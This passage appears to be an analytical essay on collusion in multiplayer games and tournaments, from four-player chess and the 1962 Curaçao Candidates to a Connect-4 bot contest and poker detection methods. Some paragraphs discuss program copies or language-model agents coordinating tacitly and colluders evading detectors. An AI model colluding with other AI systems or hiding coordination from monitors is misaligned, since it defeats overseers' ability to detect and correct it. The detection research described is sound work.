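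Aumann's condition may also be too strict. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue that an agreement shouldn't have to withstand a rival agreement that the players making it would then break. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would be better off if they both cooperated. But if they agreed to cooperate, each would then do better by defecting.

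Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a condition that avoids this problem. In their model, players can talk freely but can't make binding agreements, so an agreement lasts only if its members want to keep it. An equilibrium is coalition-proof, roughly, if no group has a better alternative that is itself safe from further defections within the group. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test. So does the joint attack on Blue, as expected from a result by Moreno and Wooders. They show that when group members can coordinate their random choices, an outcome is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after repeatedly deleting actions that are always worse.

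In take-or-pass, both-take is again coalition-proof and both-pass is not, so coalition-proofness doesn't define innocent play either. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) gives the same result with a related condition, under which a group's deviation counts only if no member would then gain by leaving it. The paper attributes this condition to Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz. Names in this literature can also be misleading. *1-Dimensional Normal Competitive Market Equilibrium* (2025) defines a "collusion-free" equilibrium by what groups could still gain by deviating, not by how the players reached it.

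Coalition-proofness is more helpful for interpreting a suspicious alliance. Suppose Red and Yellow keep sparing each other's pieces when each would clearly do better by capturing. Nothing within the game sustains such a pact, so something outside it may, such as friendship or the promise of a favour in the next game. If sparing the pieces is in each player's own interest, the pact needs no outside support, and we can't infer from it whether they arranged it. The two cases are hard to tell apart. For example, taking Red's queen would earn Yellow nine points, but Yellow would lose a partner who was attacking Blue and Green.

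### Players who cannot win but can choose who does

Late in a game, a player who can no longer win may still decide who does. Board-game players call this kingmaking. Suppose Green is out, Red and Yellow are tied on points, and whoever checkmates Blue will win. Blue will finish third in any case, but it can move its king to a square where Red will checkmate it or to one where Yellow will.

If Blue chooses Yellow, Yellow gains and Blue breaks even, but Red loses as much as it would if Yellow had bribed Blue. This isn't collusion under the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires at least two players to gain. The equilibrium conditions don't rule out this choice either. Blue can't improve its own result, so no group that includes Blue can make all its members better off, and both outcomes are strong equilibria.

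A definition of non-collusive play could deal with this by restricting how players break ties. It could require Blue to toss a coin, or to follow a rule that would give the same answer if Red and Yellow swapped names and positions. Chess.com doesn't go this far. It leaves Blue free to help Yellow out of spite towards Red, but Yellow may not ask for the help and Blue may not offer it in chat, which makes kingmaking harder to trade.

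If Blue lets Yellow win one game and Yellow returns the favour in the next, both can gain over the two games at the expense of the others. This kingmaking is then weakly collusive relative to two games without favours, although there is no collusion in either game alone.

Changing the scoring can reduce teaming but increase kingmaking. Chess.com also has a version called Solo, in which only the winner gains rating and the other three lose equally. GustavKlimtPaints recommends winner-takes-all play to people who complain about teaming, since two partners can no longer both gain rating by finishing first and second. An early alliance can still help both partners, however. If four equal players each win a quarter of their games, two who reliably eliminate the others can each win half. Solo also makes fourth place no worse than second, so a player who has fallen behind has less reason to care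 how the game ends, which probably produces more kingmakers.

### How moderators judge complaints

Since almost any helpful move could be legal, moderators look for evidence in the players' other games. According to GDII, administrators won't act on a charge of prearranged teaming based on a single game unless the players used the chat to collude. Anyone who suspects two players should check the public archive to see whether they often play together and consistently help each other.

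Few accusers seem to do this. GustavKlimtPaints estimated that "probably 98%+" of the reports were unfounded and recalled hundreds in which the two suspects had met only once. The figure is the impression of someone who was tired of reading bad reports. It also depends on the moderators' standard of proof, so it can't show how many pairs colluded without leaving enough evidence.

A player called mattedmonds objected that one game can be enough. In the game he cited, Yellow passed up a free capture of Red's queen and, three moves later, a free capture of a knight. Red then gave up a bishop for a pawn so that Yellow could capture a queen. He thought so many coincidences were extremely unlikely. VAOhlman replied that players miss obvious moves, that they may have plans an observer hasn't thought of, and that there aren't enough administrators to analyse every game this closely. He had recently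 seen a strong player miss a win in one move even after a teammate pointed it out.

Three favours in one game, two of which hurt the player who did them and one of which was returned, are much better evidence of collusion than a single double attack. But accusers choose the worst-looking games out of thousands, and some strange sequences will occur by chance in that many games.

Mattedmonds also complained about a player named "Loyal Opposite", who always helped whoever sat across the board. This is hard on the side players, who face a team in every game. Because the partner keeps changing, a search for two players who repeatedly meet would find nothing. The partner can learn what to expect from the name, much as they could from a forbidden chat message. The site also offered anonymous games, which would at least hide the name. GustavKlimtPaints preferred to deal with team-like play by changing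 the incentives, for example with winner-takes-all scoring, because he thought players would never all agree on which legal moves to forbid.

Even a long record of shared success has to be judged against how often honest players would match it. Suppose two friends sit opposite each other in eight games and take the top two places in six of them. If all four players were equally strong and alliances played no part, a given pair would take the top two places in one game in six, and about one pair in 2,300 would have a record at least this good after eight games. If ordinary, legal cooperation raised the figure for opposite players to one game in three, about one pair in 50 would have such a record, including many innocent pairs on a busy site. A moderator would do better to compare the friends' results together with each friend's results when someone else sits opposite.

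### Searching for unusual pairs

In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (2022), Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues automated a search of this kind for an online game in which 20 teams fight until one is left. Unlike in four-player chess, the players can't see the whole map, but the evidence is similar. The larger of the two datasets covered 113,060 matches and 173,603 players over three days. For each pair of opponents, the researchers recorded how often they met, how many consecutive matches they shared, how close together they started and finished, and whether they had also played as teammates.

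They then used the Isolation Forest algorithm, which repeatedly divides the data at random points. Isolating an unusual pair takes fewer divisions than isolating a typical one. The algorithm needs no examples of confirmed colluders, which suited the researchers because the game's designers had identified fewer than 100. The designers checked the 20 most unusual pairs in each dataset and judged that 14 were probably colluding in the first and 16 were definitely colluding in the second.

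These results are good enough to save investigators time but not to punish anyone automatically, and Greige and colleagues intended the system only to suggest cases for people to review. Two of the top five pairs in the first dataset had met 18 times, but the designers couldn't confirm collusion because the pairs' finishing places were too far apart. The algorithm also flagged some pairs for finishing unusually far apart, which is little reason to suspect collusion, and nobody knows how many colluders it missed. The designers judged pairs mainly by consecutive matches and close finishes, which the algorithm also used, so their agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

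Close finishes alone are weak evidence of collusion because strong teams don't finish in random places. If places were random, two given teams would finish next to each other and in the top ten in about 5 per cent of matches, and would do so in exactly three matches out of five less than once in a thousand tries. In the first dataset, however, 6,771 pairs of opponents finished in the top ten with an average gap of two places or less. Most of those pairs were probably just good at the game, since the designers' rough estimate was 500 colluding players a month.

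### Programs that share a past

The repeated-pairing test works because people who want to collude usually have to find each other and play together often, but two copies of a program don't need to. Suppose a site allows programs to play, and two strangers download the same one and meet as Red and Yellow. Neither has sought the other out, used the chat or opened a second account, and the archive contains no earlier games between them.

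The copies may still cooperate unusually well. If the program learned by playing all four seats itself, the player opposite it followed its own policy in every training game. It could have learned to spare that player's queen because that player always spared its own. This would be a convention, an arbitrary habit that works because both partners have it, and the copies would never have agreed on anything. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* makes a similar argument about language-model agents, that developers train them together on large tasks and so they learn to synchronise without discussing it. This is a conjecture about training, not an experimental result, but the shared history it describes would not appear in any archive of matches.

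Whether this breaks Chess.com's rule depends on what counts as prearrangement. The two owners have arranged nothing, and the developer may have chosen the training method only to make the program strong. But Blue may still face a team that coordinates better than two friends talking by phone could.

One could test the program by replacing one copy with an equally strong program from another developer and keeping the position the same. If the remaining copy treats the newcomer just as well, then, like Loyal Opposite, it helps whoever sits opposite. If it treats the newcomer worse, it must be recognising its copy, probably from the earlier moves. Those moves may look normal. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* investigated suspicious programs in a tournament and concluded that one can't accuse a program of collusion when the behaviour that triggers it is reasonable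 play in its own right. For example, sparing the opposite player's queen in the opening is reasonable play, but it could also be how one copy recognises another.

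## Tournaments of two-player games: Soviet chess and a Connect-4 contest

A chess game has only two players, so they have nobody to collude against. In a tournament, however, two players can fix the result of their game at the expense of competitors at other boards, who may notice nothing until they see the standings.

In a round-robin tournament, everyone plays everyone else. Chess tournaments award 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, so the two players' scores in each game add up to one. If a player loses to a friend on purpose, the friend gets half a point more than he would from a draw. The benefit of agreeing to draw is less obvious, since two equally strong players would average half a point each from a real game.

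Players who draw quickly with one another mostly gain rest. Long round-robin tournaments are exhausting, according to *Cheating in world chess championships is nothing new, study suggests*, a Washington University in St. Louis press release on research by two of the university's economists, so these players are fresher when they meet everyone else. A quick draw also spares both players the risk of losing half a point relative to the rest of the field.

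### The accusation at Curaçao

The Candidates tournament decides who will challenge the world chess champion. In 1962, eight players, five of them Soviet, met on the Caribbean island of Curaçao to play each other four times. Mikhail Tal, one of the Soviet players, fell ill and withdrew after three of the four cycles, so the others played 27 games each. Tigran Petrosian won, half a point ahead of Paul Keres and Efim Geller. All three were Soviet. Bobby Fischer, a 19-year-old American, finished fourth.

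Fischer then accused the Soviet players in *Sports Illustrated* of agreeing beforehand to draw with one another and of discussing games in progress. He also suggested that another Soviet player, Viktor Korchnoi, had lost to the three leaders on purpose. Schonberg (1962), in the *New York Times* article *Russians Scored By Bobby Fischer*, reported that American players had long said much the same in private. A Soviet sports newspaper answered that "lies run on short legs", according to *The Courier-Journal*'s *Russians Deny They Cheated* (1962).

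Petrosian, Keres and Geller did draw all twelve of their games against one another, in an average of 19 moves. The table divides the top four players' points by opponent:

| | Against the other leaders | Leaders against Fischer | Against Korchnoi, Benko, Tal and Filip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrosian | 4 from 8 games | 2½ from 4 | 11 from 15 | 17½ |
| Keres | 4 from 8 | 2 from 4 | 11 from 15 | 17 |
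| Geller | 4 from 8 | 2½ from 4 | 10½ from 15 | 17 |
| Fischer | 5 from 12 | – | 9 from 15 | 14 |

The points from the twelve draws can't have kept Fischer from first place. Those games were worth twelve points in total, whatever the results. If the three leaders had fought all twelve and every other result had stayed the same, they would still have had 51½ points between them. That is an average of just over 17, so at least one of them would have reached 17½.

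Any harm to Fischer must therefore have come through the other games, where the leaders may have played better because they were rested. All three scored more than Fischer against the four opponents they shared with him. But better form that summer could also explain this, and Fischer lost his first two games.

Korchnoi, who had no reason to protect Petrosian, believed there was a pact. Lichess' *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?* quotes his autobiography, where Korchnoi wrote that Petrosian had arranged the draws with his friend Geller and that the two had then persuaded Keres to join. The draws in effect gave each of them eight fewer games to play in a two-month tournament in the tropics. Korchnoi recalled that after Geller drew with Petrosian in ten moves, he asked Geller whom he planned to beat, and Geller answered, "You!"

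The story shows that Geller was saving his effort for other opponents, but he could have done that without an agreement. As Lichess notes, Korchnoi seems to have been giving his opinion of what happened, not describing a conversation he had heard. Arthur Bisguier, Fischer's assistant at Curaçao, declined to call it a pact because he didn't know whether the players had agreed on anything. But Standpoint's *Collusion in Curaçao* (2012) states as fact that the three had a "non-aggression pact" to conserve energy.

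### Caution, friendship and a drawn winning position

The first innocent explanation is the players' habits. Keres said he had taken risks at the previous Candidates tournament, in 1959, and it hadn't worked. Yuri Averbakh, a Soviet grandmaster, said that draws were a matter of style and that Petrosian, unlike Fischer, didn't mind them. He recalled that the judges had complained after Petrosian drew a Soviet championship game in 11 moves. Eliot Hearst, writing in *Chess Life* in August 1962, thought the Curaçao draws "give no evidence of anything particularly suspicious", because the three men had often drawn with one another before. But those earlier draws could equally have been collusive.

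Fischer's best evidence from a single game was Petrosian and Keres's last game, which they agreed to draw after 14 moves although Petrosian was winning. Lichess evaluated the final position with the chess program Stockfish and found that Petrosian had an advantage worth nearly two pawns. Keres was Petrosian's closest rival for first place, so by not playing on, Petrosian passed up a good chance to gain half a point and deprive Keres of half a point.

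This looks like a favour to a partner, but Hearst reported that late in the tournament Petrosian also offered Fischer a draw from a clearly better position. If Petrosian was just as willing to draw a better position against an outsider, caution better explains the draw with Keres. One offer to Fischer is weak evidence, though, especially since Fischer was by then too far behind to threaten anyone.

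The charge against Korchnoi is weaker. He lost to Geller, Petrosian and Keres in quick succession in the third cycle, after drawing with all of them in the first two. Korchnoi replied that if he had won those three games, Petrosian wouldn't have won the tournament, and Standpoint adds that Korchnoi almost certainly would have. That slightly overstates the case, because with every other result unchanged, three wins would have left Korchnoi and Petrosian tied at 16½. Still, if Korchnoi lost deliberately, he gave up a serious chance of winning the tournament himself, and Standpoint says that he loathed Petrosian.

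The pattern of draws is also some evidence of what kind of arrangement there might have been. If the three leaders had cared only that some Soviet player should win, drawing was an inefficient way to help, because Keres and Geller could have lost all eight of their games to Petrosian and given him 21½ points. Drawing makes more sense if each of the three wanted to win and would have liked some rest along the way. However, a team might also have avoided such blatant losses, and it had no need of them once Fischer had fallen behind.

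Pal Benko wrote in his memoirs that Petrosian and Geller secretly offered to help him beat Keres in their adjourned game from the next-to-last round, and that he sent them away. Benko won anyway, and Keres, who had been tied for first, finished half a point behind Petrosian. According to Grents (2017), in *Paul Keres VII*, Keres later said Curaçao was the closest he had come to a title match with the champion, Mikhail Botvinnik. If Benko's account is right, at least two of the supposed partners were ready to collude against the third as soon as it benefited them.

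### Soviet players at home and abroad

Soviet draws at the 1952 Interzonal in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, may have done more direct damage than those at Curaçao ten years later. The top five players qualified for the next Candidates tournament. According to *Calculating Collusion* (2010) and neighbouring posts on the chess-history blog World Chess Championship, all ten games between the five Soviet entrants were drawn, only one lasted more than 22 moves, and the Soviet players took all five places. Averbakh took the last place on a narrow tie-break over three non-Soviet players with the same score. If he had lost to even one compatriot instead of drawing, one of those three would have qualified.

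Whether ten draws out of ten is suspicious depends on how often honest players would draw. If equally matched grandmasters drew half their games, ten straight draws would happen about once in a thousand tournaments. If they drew four games in five, which is possible when both players are content with half a point, it would happen about once in nine. A 1953 editorial in the American magazine *Chess Review*, which World Chess Championship reprints, suggested a comparison with the Soviets' own tournaments. It complained that Soviet players fought hard in those tournaments and that Soviet magazines had always scorned quick draws.

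Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, made this comparison statistically, using games from international qualifying tournaments and Soviet national tournaments between 1940 and 1978. In the national tournaments, Soviet players had no foreigners to keep out, so their games there show roughly how they treated one another without that motive. If they drew more often in the international tournaments than their strength and their play at home would predict, something about those events must explain it. Moul and Nye concluded that the results were inconsistent with normal competition among the Soviet players but consistent with collusion to draw.

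The comparison controls well for friendship and style, since Petrosian and Geller were friends in Moscow as well as in Curaçao, and Petrosian played cautiously in both places. Equal strength is also a poor explanation if the players were about equally matched at home, and the researchers used ratings to adjust for differences in skill.

Fatigue is harder to rule out this way, because a player may want more rest during two months in the tropics than during a national championship. But a tired player should also want quick draws against non-Soviet opponents. At Saltsjöbaden, Alexander Kotov drew with his four compatriots in 15 to 20 moves, while *Chess Review* described him attacking most of the others with fury.

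Caution remains a possible explanation because the incentives may have differed. A player who needs to finish in the top five has less reason to gamble than one who wants to be national champion. The complaint about Petrosian's 11-move draw also suggests that judges at Soviet tournaments discouraged short draws, which could have produced a difference between home and abroad without collusion. Comparing the international qualifiers with the Soviet championships that served as qualifying events for the world title would at least make the incentives more alike.

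Even a perfect comparison couldn't distinguish an explicit agreement to draw from a tacit understanding. A Soviet player might have learned from experience that compatriots abroad usually accepted an early draw, and offered one without discussing it with anybody. The resulting games would be the same as if the players had agreed beforehand.

### How much the Soviet victories prove

Soviet players won all five Candidates tournaments from 1950 to 1962. In Moul and Nye's simulations, the chance of this was 60 per cent with collusion and 25 per cent without it. The 2006 version of the paper, which covered 1940 to 1964, put the chance with collusion at 75 per cent. If a Soviet win was equally likely in every tournament, the later figures imply a chance of about 90 per cent per tournament with collusion and 76 per cent without it. So most of the Soviet advantage came from having many strong players.

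The five victories are also weak evidence that collusion took place. Someone who thought collusion was 50 per cent likely, and then learned only that Soviet players had won all five, should raise their estimate to about 71 per cent. The draws are more informative.

World Chess Championship criticised the ratings used in the 2006 version. Soviet and Western players rarely met, so it was hard to put them on one scale. The ratings made the American Samuel Reshevsky the favourite for the 1953 Candidates tournament in Zurich, and the simulations gave him a 27 per cent chance of winning without Soviet collusion and 8 per cent with it. Yet Vasily Smyslov, who won the tournament, had four wins, nine draws and no losses against Reshevsky in their post-war games. The ratings also put the Swede Gideon Ståhlberg level with Keres and David Bronstein, who tied for second in Zurich while Ståhlberg came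 last.

If the ratings overstated the strength of Western players, the true chance of five Soviet victories without collusion was higher than 25 per cent, and the victories are even weaker evidence of collusion. This error should affect the comparison between home and abroad less, because in games between two Soviet players it doesn't matter how either would rank against an American.

Another of the blog's objections may strengthen Moul and Nye's case. The 2006 study left out games in which either player had no rating, and most of these came from Soviet championships. According to the blog, they were mostly wins by the stronger player, so leaving them out gave too much weight to draws between equals. If so, the study overestimated how often Soviet players drew at home, which would make extra draws abroad harder to detect.

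### A Connect-4 contest

It was never clear whether anyone at Curaçao had agreed to anything, but Murdoch and Zieliński's *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games* (2004) describes a contest in which their own research group colluded. The Cambridge University Computing Society held the contest in 2002 for programs that play Connect-4. In this game, two players take turns dropping tokens into the columns of an upright grid that both can see, and the first to get four in a row wins. The society added a rule that allowed players to pass, so a careful player could always force a draw.

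If all the good programs draw with one another, none of them can win the contest by playing better. Murdoch and Zieliński's group therefore entered helpers, programs that drew with outsiders but deliberately lost to a favoured program. The group's programs recognised one another during play. The rules banned open communication but didn't explicitly ban collusion between opponents.

The contest started with a league that awarded 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Consider a small league with ten independent programs that play perfectly, three helpers and one favoured program. Following Murdoch and Zieliński, we also count a draw for each program against itself:

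| | From the 10 independent programs | From the 3 helpers | From the favoured program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured program | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Each independent program | 10 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Each helper | 10 | 3 | 0 | 13 |

Without collusion, every program would draw all its games and score 14. Each helper gives up one point, and the favoured program gains all three.

This isn't collusion under the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues if we measure league points, because only one program gains, the helpers lose, and the independent programs still score 14. Suppose instead that we measure expected shares of the prize, that ties are broken at random, and that the four colluders agree to split the prize equally. Each colluder's expected share then rises from one fourteenth to one quarter, while each independent program's falls from one fourteenth to zero. The arrangement is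 therefore weakly collusive, and it harms the ten independent programs even though their scores haven't changed.

The arrangement isn't strongly collusive, because an independent program could do better by copying the favoured program exactly. The helpers would misidentify the copy as the favoured program and lose to it too, so it would tie for first with 17 points. In practice, the outsiders didn't know there was a favoured program to copy.

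Weak entrants can produce a similar table by accident. Suppose the tournament also included weak programs that lost to the independent programs but drew with the colluders, which play safely. Against each weak program, every independent program would score one more point than the favoured program. The favoured program would lead by one point with two weak programs and trail by one with four. The colluders therefore needed more helpers than there were weak entrants.

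The contest allowed ten entries per person, and three people from the group entered 30 of the 43 programs. Two of these were favoured over the other 28. Four more lost to the favoured two but beat the remaining 24. These six programs took the top six places. The favoured two finished with 142 points each, and the best independent program came seventh with 99. The league's top five went on to a knockout stage, so the group took every place in it. Its fifth-placed program had 129 points, 30 more than the best independent program.

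Anyone who looked for a pattern in the results would have discovered the group. Each of the 24 lowest helpers lost 12 matches, two to each of the six programs above it in the scheme, and lost none to outsiders. Murdoch and Zieliński suggest that an expert could look for players who are exceptionally unlucky or whose skill changes suddenly during a game, though colluders who expected this could take countermeasures.

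### Changing the tournament

Murdoch and Zieliński also suggest scoring the league more like an election. The organisers would remove the lowest-scoring programs and all the points others had earned against them, then recalculate the scores and repeat. In the small league above, they would remove the helpers first. The favoured program would drop from 17 points to 11 and each independent program from 14 to 11, so the colluders' advantage would disappear.

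When Murdoch and Zieliński applied the elimination method to the real results, it removed the lowest-ranked helpers but left the favoured programs tied with the best independent ones. Colluders might also be able to manipulate the order of elimination. Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, no voting system can be both fair and immune to manipulation, but the researchers leave open whether these results carry over to tournaments.

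After Fischer's article, chess's governing body chose a simpler remedy and replaced the Candidates tournament with a series of one-on-one knockout matches. Rivals could no longer both benefit from a quick draw, because one of them had to win the match. The Candidates returned to a round-robin format in 2013.

Knockouts are not completely safe from collusion either. In an example from Murdoch and Zieliński, Alice and Bob are partners who can beat Carol but lose to Dave, and Carol can beat Dave. Alice plays Carol first, the winner plays Dave, and the winner of that game plays Bob in the final. If Alice plays her best, she beats Carol, and Dave then beats both Alice and Bob. If Alice loses to Carol on purpose, Carol eliminates Dave, and Bob beats Carol in the final. To use this trick, though, the partners must know who can beat whom, while colluders in a league only need to recognise one another.

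Organisers could also change the scoring to 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Two players who draw twice would then get 2 points each, while two who win one game each would get 3. This would make agreed draws less attractive, but it would give partners a reason to take turns losing.

### The game being judged

The two players in a zero-sum game can't both gain, so fixing a game never counts as collusion if we judge each game separately. To capture this kind of collusion, we have to apply the definition to the whole tournament as one large game. Each entrant is then a player whose policy covers all of their games and may depend on the standings, and the payoffs are the final places or prizes.

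How well a player has played can depend on whether we judge the game or the tournament. A helper that throws away a drawn game has played badly in that game but well for its group. The favoured program did nothing wrong in any game. Only the losing side needed to act, so Murdoch and Zieliński removed the code for recognising partners from the favoured program, and anyone inspecting it would have found no evidence of collusion. Petrosian's draw with Keres may have been a poor decision in the game but a sensible one for a tired player with a tournament to finish.

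Judging the whole tournament still requires a baseline. Suppose two places are available, Zoe has finished with 5 points, and Xavier and Yasmin, who also have 5, play each other in the last round. If they draw, both qualify and Zoe is eliminated. If one wins, the loser ties with Zoe, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the remaining place. Xavier and Yasmin are equally strong, so if they play until someone wins, each of them qualifies three times out of four and Zoe half the time.

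The draw is weakly collusive compared with a game in which both players try to win, but Xavier and Yasmin don't need to agree on it. Each has good reason to play safely whatever the other does, just as Red and Yellow each had good reason to attack Blue in four-player chess. If the baseline is that everyone independently tries to qualify, the draw is ordinary play, and Zoe's complaint is with the qualifying rules. An organiser who wants every game played to win must say so, because neither the rules of chess nor the tournament table gives Xavier and Yasmin a reason to play that way.

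## Detecting collusion from the record of actions: poker and rock-paper-scissors

The helpers in the Connect-4 contest left an obvious pattern in the results, because each of them lost only to the programs above it. Most colluders leave less evidence. If a poker player raises whenever a friend does, to make the others fold, every raise is legal, and honest players would have made some of the same ones. An investigator then has to work from the record of actions, for example by estimating how each action affected every player's prospects or by measuring how closely two players' actions depend on each other.

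### How a collusion table works

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, took the first approach. Their detector relies only on the idea that colluders help each other in ways that hurt other players, so it doesn't need a list of known tricks. They distinguish collusion (for example, raising whenever your partner raises) from cheating, which uses actions or information that the game doesn't allow (for example, showing your partner your cards).

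The method starts with a value function $V_j(h)$, an estimate of how much player $j$ will win on average after the sequence of actions $h$. One way to get this estimate is to let a single fixed strategy play every seat from that point on. When player $k$ takes action $a$, player $j$'s prospects change by $V_j(ha) - V_j(h)$, where $ha$ is the sequence $h$ followed by $a$. Adding up these changes over all of $k$'s actions gives $k$'s impact on $j$:

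$$C(j,k) = \sum_{h\,:\,k\text{ acts at }h} \big[V_j(ha) - V_j(h)\big].$$

The same sum over the deals of the cards gives the impact of chance. Here is the researchers' example for one game between three players:

| | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on A** | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| **Effect on B** | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| **Effect on C** | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

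(The paper prints +2 for C's effect on A, but its totals and scores are consistent only with +1.) C won 30, entirely through luck. A and B both lost, but each one's actions helped the other.

Mazrooei and colleagues derive two scores for each pair. The Total Impact score adds up the four effects that the two players' actions have on themselves and each other, which for A and B gives −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. In a zero-sum game, the effects of each player's actions on all players add up to zero, so with three players this score equals the third player's loss from the pair's actions.

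The Marginal Impact score compares how each member of the pair treats the other with how it treats everyone else. A helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20. The pair therefore scores 33. In symbols, for players $a$ and $b$ and a third player $c$, the score is

$$[C(b,a) - C(c,a)] + [C(a,b) - C(c,b)].$$

With more than three players, the average effect on all the other players replaces the effect on $c$. The other two pairs in the example have negative scores on both measures.

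### Fourteen poker programs

The researchers knew of no suitable collection of human games with identified colluders, so they made their own. They used a short form of Texas Hold'em for three players, with two private cards each, three shared cards and two rounds of betting. A learning program developed strategies by playing against itself. To produce colluders, the researchers changed the program's objective so that each colluder maximised its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's. Against a normal opponent, the colluders had an average advantage of about 0.053 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). The researchers considered that enough for a human player to make a steady profit.

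The population had strong and weak versions of seven kinds of player. Two were partners who colluded when they met. Three played normally or defended against collusion. The last two were "accidental colluders", one of which always played as if the player on its left were its partner, and the other as if the player on its right were. Every group of three played a million hands.

Winnings alone would have been a poor guide to who was colluding. The strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 32 for the strong normal player. The weak colluders lost about 12, which was notable only because the weak normal player lost 15. The differences were small partly because each colluder played with its partner in only 12 of its 78 groups.

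The scores separated the pairs much better. These are the five highest of the 91 pairs on each measure, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Rank | Total Impact | Marginal Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong colluding partners, 100.6 | Strong and weak right-helpers, 119.6 |
| 2 | Weak colluding partners, 38.6 | Strong colluding partners, 109.2 |
| 3 | Strong and weak right-helpers, 37.5 | Weak colluding partners, 45.4 |
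| 4 | Strong left-helper and strong right-helper, 34.9 | Strong left-helper and strong right-helper, 22.0 |
| 5 | Weak left-helper and strong right-helper, 9.2 | Strong left-helper and weak right-helper, 5.4 |

The method found the weak colluders even though they were losing money. When the researchers took the value function from a weaker strategy, the same four pairs ranked highest on both measures. But two of those pairs had no arrangement. In half the possible seating orders, for example, a left-helper and a right-helper each happen to treat the other as a partner. Mazrooei and colleagues accept that human experts might have to investigate such pairs further, and they present the method as a way of deciding whom to investigate first.

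They also repeated the analysis with 100,000 hands per group, and the same four pairs still came top. They note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. But each pair's score is an average over 12 groups, so even this smaller test used 1.2 million hands in which the two players sat together. Two players who each played 400,000 hands a year would need three years to reach that total, even if they always played at the same table.

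### Collusion tables on a visible board

The construction doesn't require hidden cards. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012), the thesis behind the paper, uses a general model of turn-based games that includes chess, where players can see the state of the game on the board. When there are no cards to deal, the column for chance is unnecessary.

In the earlier three-player position, First advances and Middle can either defend, which gives First, Middle and Last scores of 5, 4 and 0, or counterattack, which gives them 1, 3 and 5. If the value function assumes that everyone maximises their own score, the expected scores before Middle acts are 5, 4 and 0, because Middle would do better by defending. Counterattacking therefore lowers First's expected score by 4 points and Middle's by 1, and raises Last's by 5. This gives Middle and Last a Total Impact of 4 and a Marginal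 Impact of 9, the highest of the three pairs on both measures.

Now suppose the value function assumes Middle will counterattack. First would then do best by holding its position, which gives everyone 3 points. By advancing, First changes the expected points from 3, 3 and 3 to 1, 3 and 5, and the counterattack itself changes nothing because the value function already accounted for it. Middle and Last now score zero on both measures. First and Last have the highest Marginal Impact of any pair, at 2, so First appears to be colluding with Last when it is actually the victim.

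The value function is therefore another form of baseline. The choice between two value functions mattered little in the poker experiment, but both came from programs that had learned normal play in the same way. Someone investigating collusion in four-player chess would have to defend the assumption that normal players would have made different moves.

Collusion tables can detect favours that don't lower the giver's own score, which a search for sacrifices misses. Suppose defending would have given First, Middle and Last 5, 3 and 1 points, so that Middle gave up nothing by counterattacking. The table would still show that Middle took 4 points from First and gave them to Last, provided the value function's estimates were based on Middle defending.

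### Mutual information

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, took the second approach, which looks at the dependence between players' actions. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one player's action reduces our uncertainty about the other's. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the result of one fair coin toss. For actions $A$ and $B$,

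$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the probability that the first player chooses $a$ and the second chooses $b$. If the players choose independently, $p(a,b)$ equals $p(a)p(b)$, every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum.

Bonjour and colleagues found that mutual information between actions is a good indication of collusion. In their experiments the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it successfully to poker.

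An example shows how the measure changes with the level of collusion. Suppose Ann wants to lose to her friend Ben in a rock-paper-scissors league. She chooses at random in every round and secretly signals her choice to him. If Ben always plays the action that beats hers, her action determines his, and their mutual information is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If he uses the signal in half of the rounds and otherwise plays at random, the mutual information falls to 0.33 bits. If he uses the signal in one round in ten, it falls to 0.014 bits.

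Such a small figure is hard to detect in a short record, because even independent players' choices can look related by chance. After 100 rounds, two independent random players would appear to share about 0.03 bits on average, which is more than Ann and Ben share when they collude in one round in ten. After 1,000 rounds, this average falls to about 0.003 bits, and Ann and Ben could usually be distinguished from independent players.

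The formula doesn't measure who benefits. If Ben always copied Ann, or always lost to her, their actions would still share 1.58 bits. Their actions could also share that much without collusion. Suppose Ann cycles through rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order out of habit, and Ben notices and beats her every time. She hasn't signalled anything, and Ben is just playing well. The record of earlier rounds, which both can see, connects their actions.

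### Taking the visible state into account

When everyone sees the whole board, players often act alike because they see the same thing. Suppose a fair coin determines the state of a game, and two players who have never met both go left on heads and right on tails. The mutual information between their actions is 1 bit, because anyone who sees one player's action knows the other's. An investigator who used mutual information alone would wrongly accuse them of colluding.

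The obvious correction is to ask how much one action reveals about the other once the state $S$ is known. This is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(A;B\mid S) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_{a,b} p(a,b\mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)\,p(b\mid s)}.$$

On heads, both players go left with probability 1, so the only term in the inner sum is the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The inner sum is also zero on tails. The conditional mutual information is therefore 0 bits, and the corrected measure does not flag the innocent pair as colluding.

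It also clears some pairs who are colluding. Suppose two players agree before the game to attack a third player's left side on heads and right side on tails. The coin then determines both their actions. Once we know how it landed, seeing one colluder's action gives us no more information about the other's, so they also score 0 bits. The same is true of any plan that specifies one action for each partner in each state, however much the partners gain or the victim loses.

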